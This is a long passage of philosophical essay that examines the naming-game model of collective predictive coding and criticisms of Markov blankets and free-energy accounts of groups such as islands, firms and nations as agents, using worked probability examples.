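Suppose Ada and Bo are looking at the same mushroom, and their language has two equally common words for mushrooms, *tok* and *mip*. Ada sees a brown cap, which a tok has with probability 0.6 and a mip with probability 0.2. Bo is lower down the slope and sees pale gills, which a tok has with probability 0.3 and a mip with probability 0.6. Based only on what each of them sees, Ada gives *tok* a probability of 0.75 and Bo gives it one in three. Someone who saw both the cap and the gills would compare 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 with 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and give *tok* a probability of 0.6.

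Bo currently calls the mushroom a mip. Ada says "tok", as she does three times in four, and Bo accepts with probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If he already called it a tok and Ada happened to say "mip", he would certainly accept, because that word fits his percept better. On any turn when Ada speaks, then, Bo switches from *mip* to *tok* with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and from *tok* to *mip* with probability 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Over many turns, the share of the time that he uses *tok* settles at

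0.375 / (0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6

Someone with both percepts would give the same answer, even though Bo never learns what Ada saw. When Bo speaks and Ada listens, her share also settles at 0.6.

Ada and Bo can reach the right proportions without agreeing on a word. If they never changed their expectations about toks and mips, they would use the same word only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Agreement has to come from the fourth step, in which they learn from the words they accept.

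The shared sign also makes the joint model more than a list of separate models. In *From joint attention to shared symbols*, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026) derive the connection from both people looking at one object. They measure it as the logarithm of the probability of the two percepts together divided by what that probability would be if the percepts were unrelated. For the brown cap and pale gills, this is ln(0.15 / 0.18) = −0.18 nats. If Bo had seen dark gills instead, which fit a tok better, it would be 0.13 nats, and the joint model's free energy would be lower than the sum of the separate free energies by that amount. The households that each watched their own cellar had no such connection, so the sum of their free energies gave no information about the valley.

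### How well the game describes people

The naming game works well in simulated pairs. Taniguchi and colleagues gave two agents different noisy views of 256 objects of four kinds and started them with unrelated private labels. Over 16 runs, agents that played the game recovered the four kinds better on average than agents that didn't communicate or agents that accepted every name. A sampler with access to both agents' percepts did not clearly do better than the game. In a second experiment, agents named ten scanned objects that they saw from different angles. The game again did better than not communicating or accepting every name, although the sampler produced more agreement on words.

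The results for larger groups are weaker. Groups of up to 16 agents also did better with the game than without communication, but all the agents started from labels based on one agent's sorting. Taniguchi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the game samples the full collective posterior for more than two agents. The recursive version of the game extends the theory to larger groups.

In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) tested ten pairs of participants to see whether people follow the acceptance rule. The members of each pair sat in separate rooms and each sorted the same 15 coloured patches into categories. They then took turns naming a patch with a letter from A to E, and the listener pressed a button to accept or reject the name. Each participant made 45 decisions with colours that were hard to tell apart and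 45 with easier ones. The researchers used each person's sorting to estimate the probability r that the rule would have accepted each name, then compared r with the person's actual decisions.

Okumura and colleagues fitted the actual probability of acceptance as a straight line, ar + b. If people followed the rule exactly, a would be 1 and b would be 0. The estimates were 0.51 for a and 0.48 for b, so people accepted almost every name that the rule would always accept, but also about half of the names that it would always reject. The relation with r was statistically significant across all participants. It was also significant individually for 18 of the 20 participants with the hard colours and for 12 with the easy ones. Most of the others with the easy colours accepted practically everything. The rule predicted people's choices better overall than the four alternatives they tried, but for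 six participants it did not do significantly better than a model that accepts names at a constant rate.

These departures from the rule would change what the pair infers. If Bo accepted names with probability 0.51r + 0.48, his use of *tok* would settle at 69 per cent when Ada speaks, and Ada's would settle at 43 per cent when Bo speaks. The correct figure for both is 60 per cent, so each would give too much weight to what the other says. These figures are rough, because few decisions in the experiment had r between 0.2 and 0.8. But they show that people's choices can track the rule without the pair carrying out the inference it was designed to produce.

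Two features of the design also limit what the result shows. The game is meant to combine separate views, but both members of a pair saw the same image and so had none to combine. The instructions told participants to work together and said that sharing names was crucial, which may have made them more willing to accept a partner's names. Taniguchi treats the experiment as some support for the hypothesis but says the evidence is not yet sufficient.

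*Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024) extends the model from naming objects to scientific research, which makes the suggestion that a discipline's theories are its generative model more precise. Scientists' separate observations would correspond to the oₖ, and their shared theory to w. The fit is loose in at least one respect, because scientists publish their data and methods, while players of the naming game exchange only names.

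Taniguchi also uses the hypothesis to explain why large language models contain so much information about a world they have never perceived. If words encode what many people have perceived, a model that learns to predict text indirectly learns about those perceptions. Taniguchi therefore regards a language model as a model of collective intelligence, and *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) calls it a collective world model. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation would also work. People write about what they see, so text would contain information about the world even if words did not arise through anything like a naming game.

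### What a "super-agent" would add

*Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) introduced a "society-wide" free-energy principle as a speculation, and Taniguchi still called it speculative in 2024. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) is less tentative and describes groups that form symbols as an integrated cognitive process that minimizes free energy at the level of society.

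The naming game is only indirectly connected to free energy. In the example, Bo's long-run proportions of 0.6 and 0.4 are the belief about w with the lowest free energy. But neither player calculates the free energy, and a listener sometimes accepts a word that makes the pair's current choice less probable. Taniguchi acknowledges that the game works by sampling, and that no one has yet invented a language game that performs variational inference. "Society minimizes free energy" therefore describes where the game tends to end up.

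In *Atom as an Agent*, Hashimoto and Taniguchi (2026) say that agents connected through a shared variable can be viewed as an integrated cognitive system, or "super-agent", though they note that the mathematics is standard latent-variable modelling. By an agent they mean anything that has its own predictive model, infers the shared variable from what it observes, and adjusts the model as it learns. They apply this definition to the atoms in a magnet. Each atom "observes" its own spin, and the shared variable that emerges is the magnetization, which measures how far the spins line up. A magnet is therefore a super-agent too, and calling a community one in this sense attributes no more agency to it than to a magnet.

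It might still have a boundary. In collective predictive coding, the sign makes the members' percepts independent of one another:

p(z₁, z₂ | w) = p(z₁ | w) p(z₂ | w)

This has the same form as the condition for a Markov blanket, but the sign separates the members from each other, while a community's blanket would have to separate all of them from the outside world. A proponent could build the sensory side of that blanket from everything the members see and hear. But the basic model has nothing to serve as the active side, because it has no variable through which the community affects what it observes.

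Extensions of the model don't yet fill this gap. Hashimoto and Taniguchi hold the observations fixed while the atoms learn. *System 0/1/2/3* treats the members' actions as given information from which the group infers its signs. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) combines symbolic communication with active inference, in which agents act to control bodily states. Taniguchi and colleagues leave action and its effects on the environment to future work.

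Ada and Bo's case suggests what collective action would require. Suppose toks are edible, mips are not, and Ada and Bo must decide together whether to pick the mushroom. If their decisions over many mushrooms depended on the combined probability (0.6 here) rather than on Ada's 0.75 or Bo's one in three, there would be some reason to say that the pair acts on a joint belief. This would not be enough for the group-agent claim, which also requires a lasting boundary around the pair. The naming experiments did not measure joint decisions, since participants only accepted or rejected names.

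### Whether the niche is an agent

Proponents of larger agents can reply to the account of culture as expectations by including the niche in their theory. If paths, arrows and traffic lights hold some of a culture's expectations, perhaps these objects minimize free energy too. Nomura and Horii credit Constant and colleagues (2018) with formalizing niche construction as a way of minimizing free energy by changing the environment. The later work on variational ecology treats a worn trail as a model of the people who walk on it.

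A simple calculation bears this out. Suppose that each crossing of a lawn wears a trail down by 0.002 centimetres, and that a tenth of the wear grows back each week. With n crossings per week, the depth h changes as

dh/dt = 0.002n − 0.1h

With 100 crossings a week, the trail settles at a depth of 2 centimetres, and with 200 it settles at 4. We can also write the equation as a descent:

dh/dt = −∂F/∂h, where F = 0.05(h − 0.02n)²

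Apart from a constant, this F is the free energy of a simple Gaussian model in which the depth of the trail encodes an estimate of the traffic. The trail goes down the gradient of F, and multiplying its depth by 50 gives the traffic. The reply is therefore mathematically correct, but these properties are not enough to make the trail an agent, because a cooling cup of tea has them too. The tea follows an equation of the same form, with the temperature of the room in place of the traffic, and its temperature ends up as an excellent estimate of the room's.

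Unlike the tea, the trail affects what it tracks. If a gardener fills it with turf, fewer people will cross there, so changing the "estimate" changes what happens next. This meets one part of the requirement that an agent should act on its model. However, the trail's only influence is to attract more people the more visible it is. It doesn't select among courses of action by their expected free energy, as the council did with its sluice. We can also predict the effect of the turf by knowing that walkers like visible trails and how fast grass regrows, without attributing any beliefs to the trail.

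Even if the trail were an agent, its walkers would not be part of it. The claim that the group is an agent requires a boundary around both people and trails, and evidence that this larger system acts on an estimate of its own.

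## The objection that the attribution only redescribes what is already known

Suppose an island buys its grain from the mainland. When the mainland harvest fails, the price of grain rises, merchants order less, households eat more potatoes, and the island's council opens the storehouses. A believer in collective agents would say the island inferred the failed harvest from the price and acted on the inference.

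Some critics say the claim is false. They might point out that the islanders telephone their cousins on the mainland, so news of the harvest reaches them without passing through the harbour, and the island lacks the boundary that the claim requires. Other critics accept the boundary but say the claim is empty, because anyone who knows what merchants, households and councillors do when grain is expensive learns nothing more from "the island inferred a bad harvest".

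Measurements of who influences whom might satisfy a critic who thinks the claim is false, but not one who thinks it is empty, since even an accurate claim can merely redescribe what is already known. The second critic wants a successful prediction that the account of merchants and households doesn't already supply. The two objections can't both apply to the same claim, because an empty claim can't be false. People who raise both usually mean that the general principle is empty and that a particular claim about boundaries or agency is false.

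Steven Byrnes argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that the whole principle is empty. He calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, as its proponents broadly accept, and notes that any proved theorem is a tautology in the same sense. Theorems are often useful, so his objection has to be that this one isn't. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* rejects his arguments but agrees that active inference has limits as a general theory of agency. It compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although physicists have gone beyond it. This defence depends on active inference having proved useful, and its usefulness for studying brains doesn't automatically extend to islands.

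### Whether the boundary is in the model or in the world

The best-known criticism of the free energy principle's boundaries is that they belong to the researcher's model. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) distinguish two meanings of "Markov blanket" in the literature.

A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for reasoning with a model. Bruineberg and colleagues adapt Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge may set off the alarm, and the neighbours may telephone if it sounds. Someone who wants to estimate whether anything moved needs to know about the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Once they know these, the neighbours' calls add no information about the movement. The four variables are therefore the movement's blanket, but they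 do not form a physical boundary, as the walls of the house do.

A Friston blanket is a boundary that is supposed to exist in the system itself, like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues trace the idea largely to a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift in a "primordial soup". Friston mapped which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected ones as the interior, and found their blanket by tracing connections. The blanket particles surrounded the interior, much as a membrane would. But the forces in the simulation worked only at short range, so particles connected to the interior would be expected to be near it. Friston also left the Newtonian forces between particles out of the map, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a different map. Bruineberg and colleagues accuse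 him of treating a feature of this map as a feature of the soup.

The rule for finding blankets can also give odd results. In the knee-jerk reflex, a doctor's hammer and the patient's motor command can each activate the same spinal neurons. Because they share an effect, the hammer belongs to the motor command's blanket, and so counts as part of the patient's interface with the world. By the same rule, if either the council or a storm can close the island's harbour, the storm is in the blanket of the council's decision.

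Conditional independence depends on which variables are in the model, which is a more damaging point for collective agents. Suppose the mainland harvest fails in half of all years. After a failure, the harbour price is low, middling or high with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After a good harvest, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The council sees only the price. It never opens the storehouses when the price is low, opens them half the time when the price is middling, and always opens them when the price is high.

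A researcher who records all three price levels finds a perfect blanket, because once the price is known, the council's decision gives no further information about the harvest. Another researcher studies the same island over the same years but records only whether the price was low. In years when it wasn't, the probability that the harvest failed is 75 per cent if the council opened the storehouses and 50 per cent if it didn't. This researcher finds no blanket, because the council's decision gives information about the harvest that the recorded price doesn't.

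One can fairly reply that the second researcher kept poor records, because the example stipulates what the council sees. In a real society, however, researchers have to decide how finely to describe a price, a rumour or an official. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the standard way to choose among such models is to find the simplest one that explains the available data, so the choice can change with the data. Researchers cannot settle the choice by picking the last link in the chain of causes, because they can always find a closer one. For example, the price on the harbour board reaches the council through a clerk, the clerk's letter and the reader's eyes.

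*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) ties the identity of things to their blankets more directly. It defines a type of object by how its blanket behaves over time, and states that this definition is specific to an environment. Applied to societies, the definition would put two islands with very different governments in one class if their harbours behaved alike, and might put an island in a new class because the mainland had changed. This could be a good way to sort islands for some purposes, but it isn't obviously a way to find out which of them have beliefs.

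Bruineberg and colleagues set out three positions that a proponent might take. A literalist holds that the world really is a network of nested blankets. A realist holds that blankets in a model represent real boundaries. An instrumentalist holds only that it is useful to model the world this way. They argue that the first two positions need premises that the mathematics doesn't supply, so anyone who holds them needs to give a further argument. They consider the third safer but less interesting. One passage they examine is the 2018 example of web nodes that are supposed to form a blanket around a province. Those nodes are "carefully chosen", whereas the surface of a cell doesn't have to be chosen by anyone.

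Other critics make slightly different distinctions. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, separates the models scientists use to understand organisms from any models organisms use to get around, and argues that those in the free-energy literature are the scientists' models. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, distinguishes a model's formal structure from its construal, which is what its users take the structure to be about. Andrews thinks much of both the praise and the criticism of the principle has been mistaken. On this view, the formal structure alone implies nothing about an island, so studying the island can't refute it. Only the construal, which assigns the price, the storehouses and the council to their places in the mathematics, can be true or false.

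Ramstead replies in *The empire strikes back* (2021) that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in two mathematical settings, static inference for Pearl blankets and systems that change randomly over time for Friston blankets. He adds that critics have neglected an instrumentalist reading of the principle. The first point answers the charge that proponents switched to a different concept when they moved from graphs to living things. The second helps the group-agent claim less, because if an island's boundary is only a useful device, then so is the agent inside it.

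Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but think Bruineberg and colleagues have drawn it too sharply. They propose a continuum from instrumental to ontological blankets, and a similar continuum from being a model to having a model. This seems right about at least some cases. A storehouse whose stock rises and falls with the harvests is a model of them in a thin sense, while a council that keeps and consults a table of past harvests has a model of them in a much richer sense. Where a given society falls on the continuum still has to be shown.

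In a commentary published with the target article, the philosopher Wanja Wiese objects that many theories of mind assume a boundary between a system and its surroundings, and that none of them derives it from premises that don't already presuppose it. He thinks the principle's real contribution is to let us describe the same internal states both as physical processes and as beliefs about the outside. This is a good defence when the system is a person, because everyone agrees that a person ends somewhere, even if they disagree about where. But whether a culture has a boundary of the relevant kind is what's in dispute, so a proponent can't take the assumption from theories of individual minds.

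Some realists accuse their opponents of a "literalist fallacy", which is to infer that a model is only an instrument because it does not match the world. Astronomers treat planets as points when they calculate orbits, and the orbits are real even though no planet is a point. This reply succeeds against anyone who rejects collective agents just because no society literally contains a probability distribution, but it gives no reason to accept realism about any particular society. In another commentary, Danielle Williams says that a realist still has to explain how the parts of the model correspond to physical things, though she allows that the correspondence may be messy.

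Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, go further and argue that critics who accuse them of confusing the map with the territory misunderstand what the free energy principle is about. They say it describes things that behave as if they were maps of their surroundings, as most things do. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the argument and metaphorically calls the principle a map of any possible map that a physical system could hold or that anyone could make of the system. On this view, saying that a system carries a map is an ordinary statement about the system. Ramstead and colleagues agree that people can still reify a model by mistake.

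I think the argument rebuts the charge of a logical mistake, but a critic who calls the claim empty can accept all of it. If most things behave as if they were maps, we learn very little about islands from being told that they do too.

### If pebbles qualify

Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, call this the pebble challenge. A pebble keeps its shape for a long time. One can statistically separate its interior from its surroundings and describe it as staying within a range of probable states. If meeting these conditions is enough to minimize free energy, then pebbles minimize it about as well as anything else does.

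Friston anticipated the problem in a 2007 paper with Klaas Stephan, where they ask what distinguishes a plant from a stone. They answer that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and stays far from equilibrium, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff find some merit in this, but note that stones also exchange energy with their surroundings, for example by giving off heat. Being out of equilibrium is too broad a criterion in any case. Bruineberg and colleagues cite one analysis that treats the Watt governor, the pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine's speed, as a system that minimizes free energy, and another that applies Markov blankets to enzyme reactions.

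Even if a nation has a Markov blanket, this is weak evidence that it is an agent if nearly all comparable non-agents have one too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain nation is an agent, and then learns that it has a blanket. If every agent has a blanket and so do 95 per cent of comparable non-agents, the probability rises to 10.5 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the non-agents had one, it would rise to 53 per cent.

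Another of van Es and Kirchhoff's examples suggests that the test leaves out a condition, namely that the system must keep itself going. In an egg-and-spoon race, one can treat the egg as the internal states, the spoon as the sensory states and the runner as the outside world. The egg's sensory states stay within safe limits while it is in the spoon, and it stays there only because the runner keeps it there. A village that survives on a distant government's subsidies might be in the same position. We could infer from its persistence that something keeps it going, but not that the village itself does.

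Kirchhoff and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2018, when they distinguished mere from adaptive active inference. Two pendulum clocks on a shared beam fall into step, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. This is mere active inference, because each clock only responds to the current push. An adaptive system can change how it deals with its surroundings based on what its actions would bring about. Van Es and Kirchhoff summarize the central idea by saying that an autonomous system can modulate its exchange with the environment.

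This excludes the pebble, the egg and probably the clocks. The island looks more promising, because its council can order grain early when it expects a bad year. But the councillors and merchants are already adaptive agents. To attribute the adaptive inference to the island, one would have to show that the island as a whole compares possible futures, and not only the people who run it.

Proponents later offered a finer classification. They use "particle" for anything with a Markov blanket, whatever its size, and call a particle active if it has active states and inert if it doesn't. An active particle is "strange" if its active states don't directly influence its internal states, and ordinary if they do. A strange particle's internal states can therefore be described as inferring the particle's own actions, as well as the outside world, from what it senses. Friston and his collaborators suggest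 that this gives strange particles at least an appearance of agency.

The criterion is well defined, but it gives odd results for institutions. Suppose the council can tell that its storehouses are open only when it sees the harbour price fall. Its actions are hidden from it, so it could count as strange. If it hires a clerk to report on the storehouses, its actions influence its internal states directly, and it seems to become ordinary. Yet most people would think the clerk made it better able to act. A proponent can avoid this result by classifying the clerk's report as a sensory state, but then whether the council counts as an agent depends on how a researcher classifies the report, which brings back the earlier problem about models. A simple thermostat also seems to have the required structure, since the heater affects the thermostat only by warming the room.

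### What living things do that blankets don't

Van Es and Kirchhoff themselves look for what is missing in the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats the mind as the activity by which a living being maintains itself and makes sense of its surroundings. Its followers define an autonomous system as one that is operationally closed and precarious. A system is operationally closed if every process in it depends on at least one other and helps make at least one other possible. It is precarious if its processes would run down without this mutual support.

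Unlike a pebble, a state might have operational closure. Taxes pay the police, the police enforce the courts' rulings, and the courts make people pay their taxes. Van Es and Kirchhoff hope to express operational closure in terms of the free-energy principle, so that the principle can be used to distinguish living from nonliving things.

In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, who belong to the enactive school, doubt that the two theories fit together so easily. They think proponents who equate life with self-organization and persistence have left out self-production. A crystal organizes itself, holds together and persists, but it doesn't keep regenerating the processes that produce it. They also deny that operational closure is the same as a Markov blanket. A network that is closed in their sense is open to many outside influences, including some that no boundary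 mediates, such as gravity or radiation. The processes that keep a cell distinct from its surroundings, such as maintaining its membrane or defending it against viruses, are parts of the network rather than something at its edge.

If they are right, a state could be autonomous without having a Markov blanket. Foreign money, songs and diseases might reach every part of it by routes that no official controls, while its taxes, police and courts continue to support one another. Someone could then believe in collective autonomy but reject the free-energy argument for it. A region could also have a clear statistical boundary without any self-maintaining organization.

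Di Paolo and colleagues' deeper objection is that a steady state leaves no room for history. They argue that living things, and people above all, keep changing what is possible for them. They call a change historical when it alters the variables, constraints or laws by which a system develops, rather than only its current state. When a telephone cable reaches the island, for example, the number of calls per day becomes a new variable, and the harbour price is no longer the only source of news.

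They think such changes are built into agency. They define adaptivity as a system's capacity to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings so that it avoids heading for breakdown. Suppose that after several bad harvests the islanders drain a marsh and grow their own wheat. This would tempt an observer to call the island an agent, but it also breaks the link between the mainland's harvest and the island's food supply, which ends the old steady state. A model that assumes fixed probabilities therefore fits worst in the clearest cases of collective action like this one.

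Di Paolo and colleagues consider two ways to reconcile change with a steady state. The first is to treat apparent changes as moves between existing regimes, within a steady state that can be seen only over a long period. This would work for the staircase where people keep either left or right. If the custom flipped at random about once a century, one long-run distribution would cover both customs, though roughly three out of four thirty-year records would contain only one. But this approach treats every activity as part of a routine, and learning to drive or giving up an old pursuit for good is not a routine in that sense. The second is to require a steady state only within each regime and let new regimes appear. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that this leaves the transitions unexplained, including what sets them off and what guides the system through them.

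Proponents such as Van Es and Kirchhoff concede that organisms are not strictly in steady states, and treat the steady state as an approximation over a stated period, such as the 24 hours of a daily rhythm. The version of the mathematics that describes paths through time doesn't need a steady state. The steady-state approximation may be adequate for studying how a village gets through an ordinary year. It is much less useful for explaining how a village of fishermen became a village of wheat farmers, a kind of change that a theory of culture should help explain.

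Di Paolo and colleagues don't reject particular applications of the principle to data, and they offer no proof that a future version couldn't accommodate history. They mainly argue that the principle as it stands is incompatible with enaction, so a proponent with no attachment to enaction can accept the incompatibility and keep the principle. The observation that people and their institutions acquire new possibilities is harder to set aside. This is an objection of the "false" kind, and records of an actual community could support it or count against it. In a separate technical literature, including *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), researchers question whether Markov blankets arise as readily as the theory assumes.

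### Objections about culture itself

Most of these arguments would apply to a bacterium as well as to a nation. When Ramstead, Badcock and Friston first extended the principle to culture in 2018, *Physics of Life Reviews* published their article with comments, some of which were about this extension.

*Beyond blanket terms* (2018), by Jelle Bruineberg and Casper Hesp, whom Di Paolo and colleagues credit with being among the few to notice that a Markov blanket differs from operational closure, challenges the explanatory value of the free-energy approach. This puts Bruineberg and Hesp closer to the critics who find the claim empty. In the case of culture, if a historian already knows why a village keeps its fast days, being told that fasting lowers the village's free energy gives the historian no new reason to expect the custom to survive a famine, or to lapse when the young people leave.

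Samuel Veissière pointed out in his comment that a theory of nested boundaries doesn't explain how people work out what others think and expect, which is largely how they learn a custom. He later helped to fill this gap in *Thinking Through Other Minds*, written with Ramstead, Friston and others. But that paper relies on people's models of each other, so it strengthens the individual-level account of culture and barely affects the claim that groups are agents.

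Loet Leydesdorff, who studies communication in science, directed his comment at the step from organisms to socio-cultural evolution. One difficulty with that step is that people, unlike cells, can read descriptions of themselves. If a newspaper reports that the islanders always hoard grain when the price reaches a certain level, some of them may start to hoard earlier, and the council may forbid it. A model of a community may therefore stop being accurate once the community learns of it, and a proponent would have to include the published model among the influences on the islanders.

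Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018) replied to the commentators in *Variational neuroethology*. The later argument that niches stabilize groups addresses the objection that communities are too fleeting to have boundaries. It is a weaker reply to the question of what the collective description adds, since harbour walls and written laws are already part of the ordinary explanation of why people keep doing what they did before.

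One can also take cultural boundaries seriously without supposing that they enclose a collective agent. In a commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett suggest that people and other animals may represent their own blankets, as beliefs about what they can and can't control. They propose testing whether people who are unsure of their control try things out to learn where it ends. The evidence so far is tentative, and the hypothesis concerns the boundary between one person and the world, but one could ask whether people also represent the boundaries of their groups. The islanders may have firm and widely shared beliefs about who counts as an islander, and may treat a cousin on the telephone differently from a stranger at the harbour. Such a boundary would have real effects on what people do, and one could look for it by interviewing them.

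## Whether a society has the boundary and stability the argument needs

Interviews could establish where the islanders think their community ends, but the group-agent claim requires a statistical boundary, which might lie elsewhere or not exist. The community must also change more slowly than its members and have a steady state. De Vries sets these three conditions for an agent made of agents. His only example is a sketch of a robot football team, which he calls schematic and not a formal derivation. I know of no study that measures all three conditions in a human group. Reasoning about ant colonies, firms, nations and cultures has to rely mostly on familiar facts.

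### The boundary

De Vries requires members to influence each other only through their blankets, as when one member changes something in the shared surroundings and another senses the change. He divides each member's sensory and active states into outward-facing ones, which together form the group's blanket, and inward-facing ones, through which it interacts with other members. The group's interior contains the members' internal states, their inward-facing states, and the parts of the surroundings through which the members affect one another.

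An ant colony fits this scheme fairly well. In many species a minority of the workers forage while the queen, the brood and the other workers stay in the nest, so most of the colony meets the outside world through the foragers. Scent trails lie outside the ants' bodies, but they belong to the colony's interior because ants use them to influence each other. Heat, damp and parasites also get into the nest, so someone would still have to measure whether the foragers' contacts screen it off. Waade and colleagues think it may be hard to tell internal states from blanket states even in a simulation where ant-like agents solve a maze together.

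If each person in a firm of 1,000 is treated as a single unit, anyone with a direct tie to an outsider belongs to the blanket. If 95 per cent of the staff have such a tie, 50 people are left inside, and if 99.9 per cent do, only one is. Once we count spouses, friends and telephone contacts, the figure is surely 100 per cent, and the firm has no interior. This is an odd result, because a firm is still a firm when all its staff have ties to outsiders.

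De Vries's scheme avoids it by dividing up people's states instead of the people. A saleswoman's calls to customers are part of the blanket, and her calls to the warehouse are part of the interior. But under this scheme, almost any group of people has a blanket. If 1,000 strangers were picked from a telephone directory, their dealings with everyone else would form a blanket around them in the same way. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, who defend the free-energy principle, accept the general point in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They write that the definition of a blanket is too broad to be of practical use, since every element of a system has one at every moment.

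The best argument that a firm has a boundary is that its internal states are its records, budgets and rules, not its people. Employees come and go, but the order book, the ledger and the rules about who may sign a contract remain. De Vries's scheme allows for this, because staff influence each other through them. An employee's friends and relatives then don't threaten the boundary, as long as the researcher has included every route by which what she hears from them reaches the records.

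To find out, a researcher would have to list the firm's channels to the outside, such as orders, invoices and market reports, and check whether the firm's records carry information about the market that those channels don't. For example, demand might be strong in 80 of 100 weeks in which the listed channels had the same recent history. If the firm's budget forecast growth in 50 of those weeks, and demand was strong in 45 of them and in 35 of the other 50, the forecast would carry about 0.032 nats of information about demand beyond what the channels provide. Sampling noise alone would produce about 0.005 nats. Someone at the firm is therefore probably learning about demand through a channel missing from the list, perhaps a relative who works for a customer.

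The researcher could add that route to the blanket. But if the blanket has to grow until it covers the staff's dinners with their relatives, it includes the people the reply was supposed to leave out. The researcher would also have to test whether changing a record changes the firm's behaviour, because some firms have a budget that everyone ignores and are guided instead by what is in people's heads.

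A nation has an obvious legal boundary of customs posts, passport desks and embassies, but foreign news, money and software mostly bypass it. A culture's boundary is harder to place. A bilingual teacher takes in both of her cultures through the same eyes and ears, so it is unclear which of her sensory states receive input from outside a given culture. One could treat a culture's texts and rituals as its interior, and translations and visitors as its Markov blanket. This might work for a secluded religious order, but it is hard to see how it would work for a musical culture like jazz.

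### Overlapping membership and migration

A nurse may belong to a hospital, a trade union, a church and two nations. De Vries's scheme can describe this without contradiction, because the same conversation can face inward for the union and outward for the hospital. But social groups don't always nest the way cells and organs do. A liver cell belongs to one liver, which belongs to one body. A church with members in forty countries isn't part of any one nation and doesn't contain any of them, so churches and nations don't form successive levels. If both were agents, they would share some of their parts, and the argument from cells to societies doesn't explain how such agents work.

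Much of the nurse's behaviour probably divides into roles that each belong to one group, as a proponent could argue. Her decision whether to strike doesn't divide this way, since she may weigh her patients, her colleagues and her rent in a single judgement. The sermons she hears in church could also influence it, so for the hospital to have a blanket, the researcher has to count them among its sensory states.

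Migration raises a similar problem. A group can survive turnover of its members, but migrants usually keep their old ties, and through them they get news that doesn't pass through any border post. The border may still be a good approximation of the society's boundary if only a few people get news this way, but if a tenth of the population does, news of a crop failure or a coup may spread through the country before any official has heard of it.

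### Speed

De Vries's second condition is that each member's own inference settles faster than members influence one another, so that a few slowly changing quantities can describe the group. Such quantities are easy to find. Ants meet and part in seconds, while a colony's food store may take weeks to change. A nation's laws and a language's grammar can outlast the people who use them.

It is less clear that people influence each other more slowly than they reason individually. In a meeting, colleagues interrupt one another mid-argument and may together work out an idea that none had at the start. Groups can also change faster than their members' settled views. A bank run may be over in a day, although most of the depositors have had the same attitude to saving for decades. The ratio between the speeds of social and individual processes in a firm or nation therefore depends on which quantities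 the researcher compares.

Strangers also meet this condition better than colleagues do, because they hardly influence each other. The two bakeries on the street had a common price only because each baker responded quickly to the other. A separation of speeds is therefore evidence for a collective agent only if there is also evidence that the members affect one another strongly enough to have something in common.

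### Growth and transformation

In their 2020 account of representation, Ramstead and colleagues explain that a living system exists by continually returning to the same states, or close to them. A mature ant colony may do this from year to year, but over its lifetime it is founded, grows and dies out. Most firms try not to return to last year's state. A nation whose output grows by 2 per cent a year doubles that output in about 35 years and may never return to the old level.

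Researchers usually deal with a trend by studying departures from it, or ratios such as the share of income that households spend on food. This is legitimate, but it changes the claim to one about the stability of a pattern of change that the researcher has picked out. Many ratios also drift. In today's rich countries, for example, the share of workers employed in farming has fallen from more than half to a few per cent.

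Even where there is no growth, the records are usually too short to confirm a steady state. If a measure of trust between citizens takes 20 years to get halfway back to its usual level after a disturbance, each year's departure from that level should be about 0.966 times the previous year's. If trust had no usual level and drifted at random, the figure would be 1. A century of records gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.026, which is too imprecise to tell the two cases apart. Separating them by three standard errors would take about 520 years of records, and few people would expect a nation to follow the same rule for that long.

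### From a boundary to inference

Even if a society has a boundary and a steady state, it may not follow that its internal states infer anything. Two technical critiques cast doubt on that conclusion, though neither is about societies.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that the literature defines a blanket in two ways that are not equivalent. The first definition requires that the inside and the outside never directly influence each other. The second requires that the inside give no further information about the outside once the blanket's present state is known. They construct small linear systems that meet only the first definition and others that meet only the second.

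The firm's ledger shows how the first definition can be met while the second is not. Demand for the firm's product is strong half the time and weak half the time, and it stays the same from one week to the next with probability 0.9. Orders are high with probability 0.8 when demand is strong and 0.2 when it is weak. The firm learns about demand only from its orders, and the ledger records last week's. Suppose orders are high this week. If they were also high last week, the probability that demand is strong is 0.92. If they were low last week, it is 0.58. The ledger thus carries information about demand that this week's orders don't, even though everything in it came in through the order desk. The second definition fails because the firm has a memory, and it is hard to see how a firm without one could have much of a model of its market.

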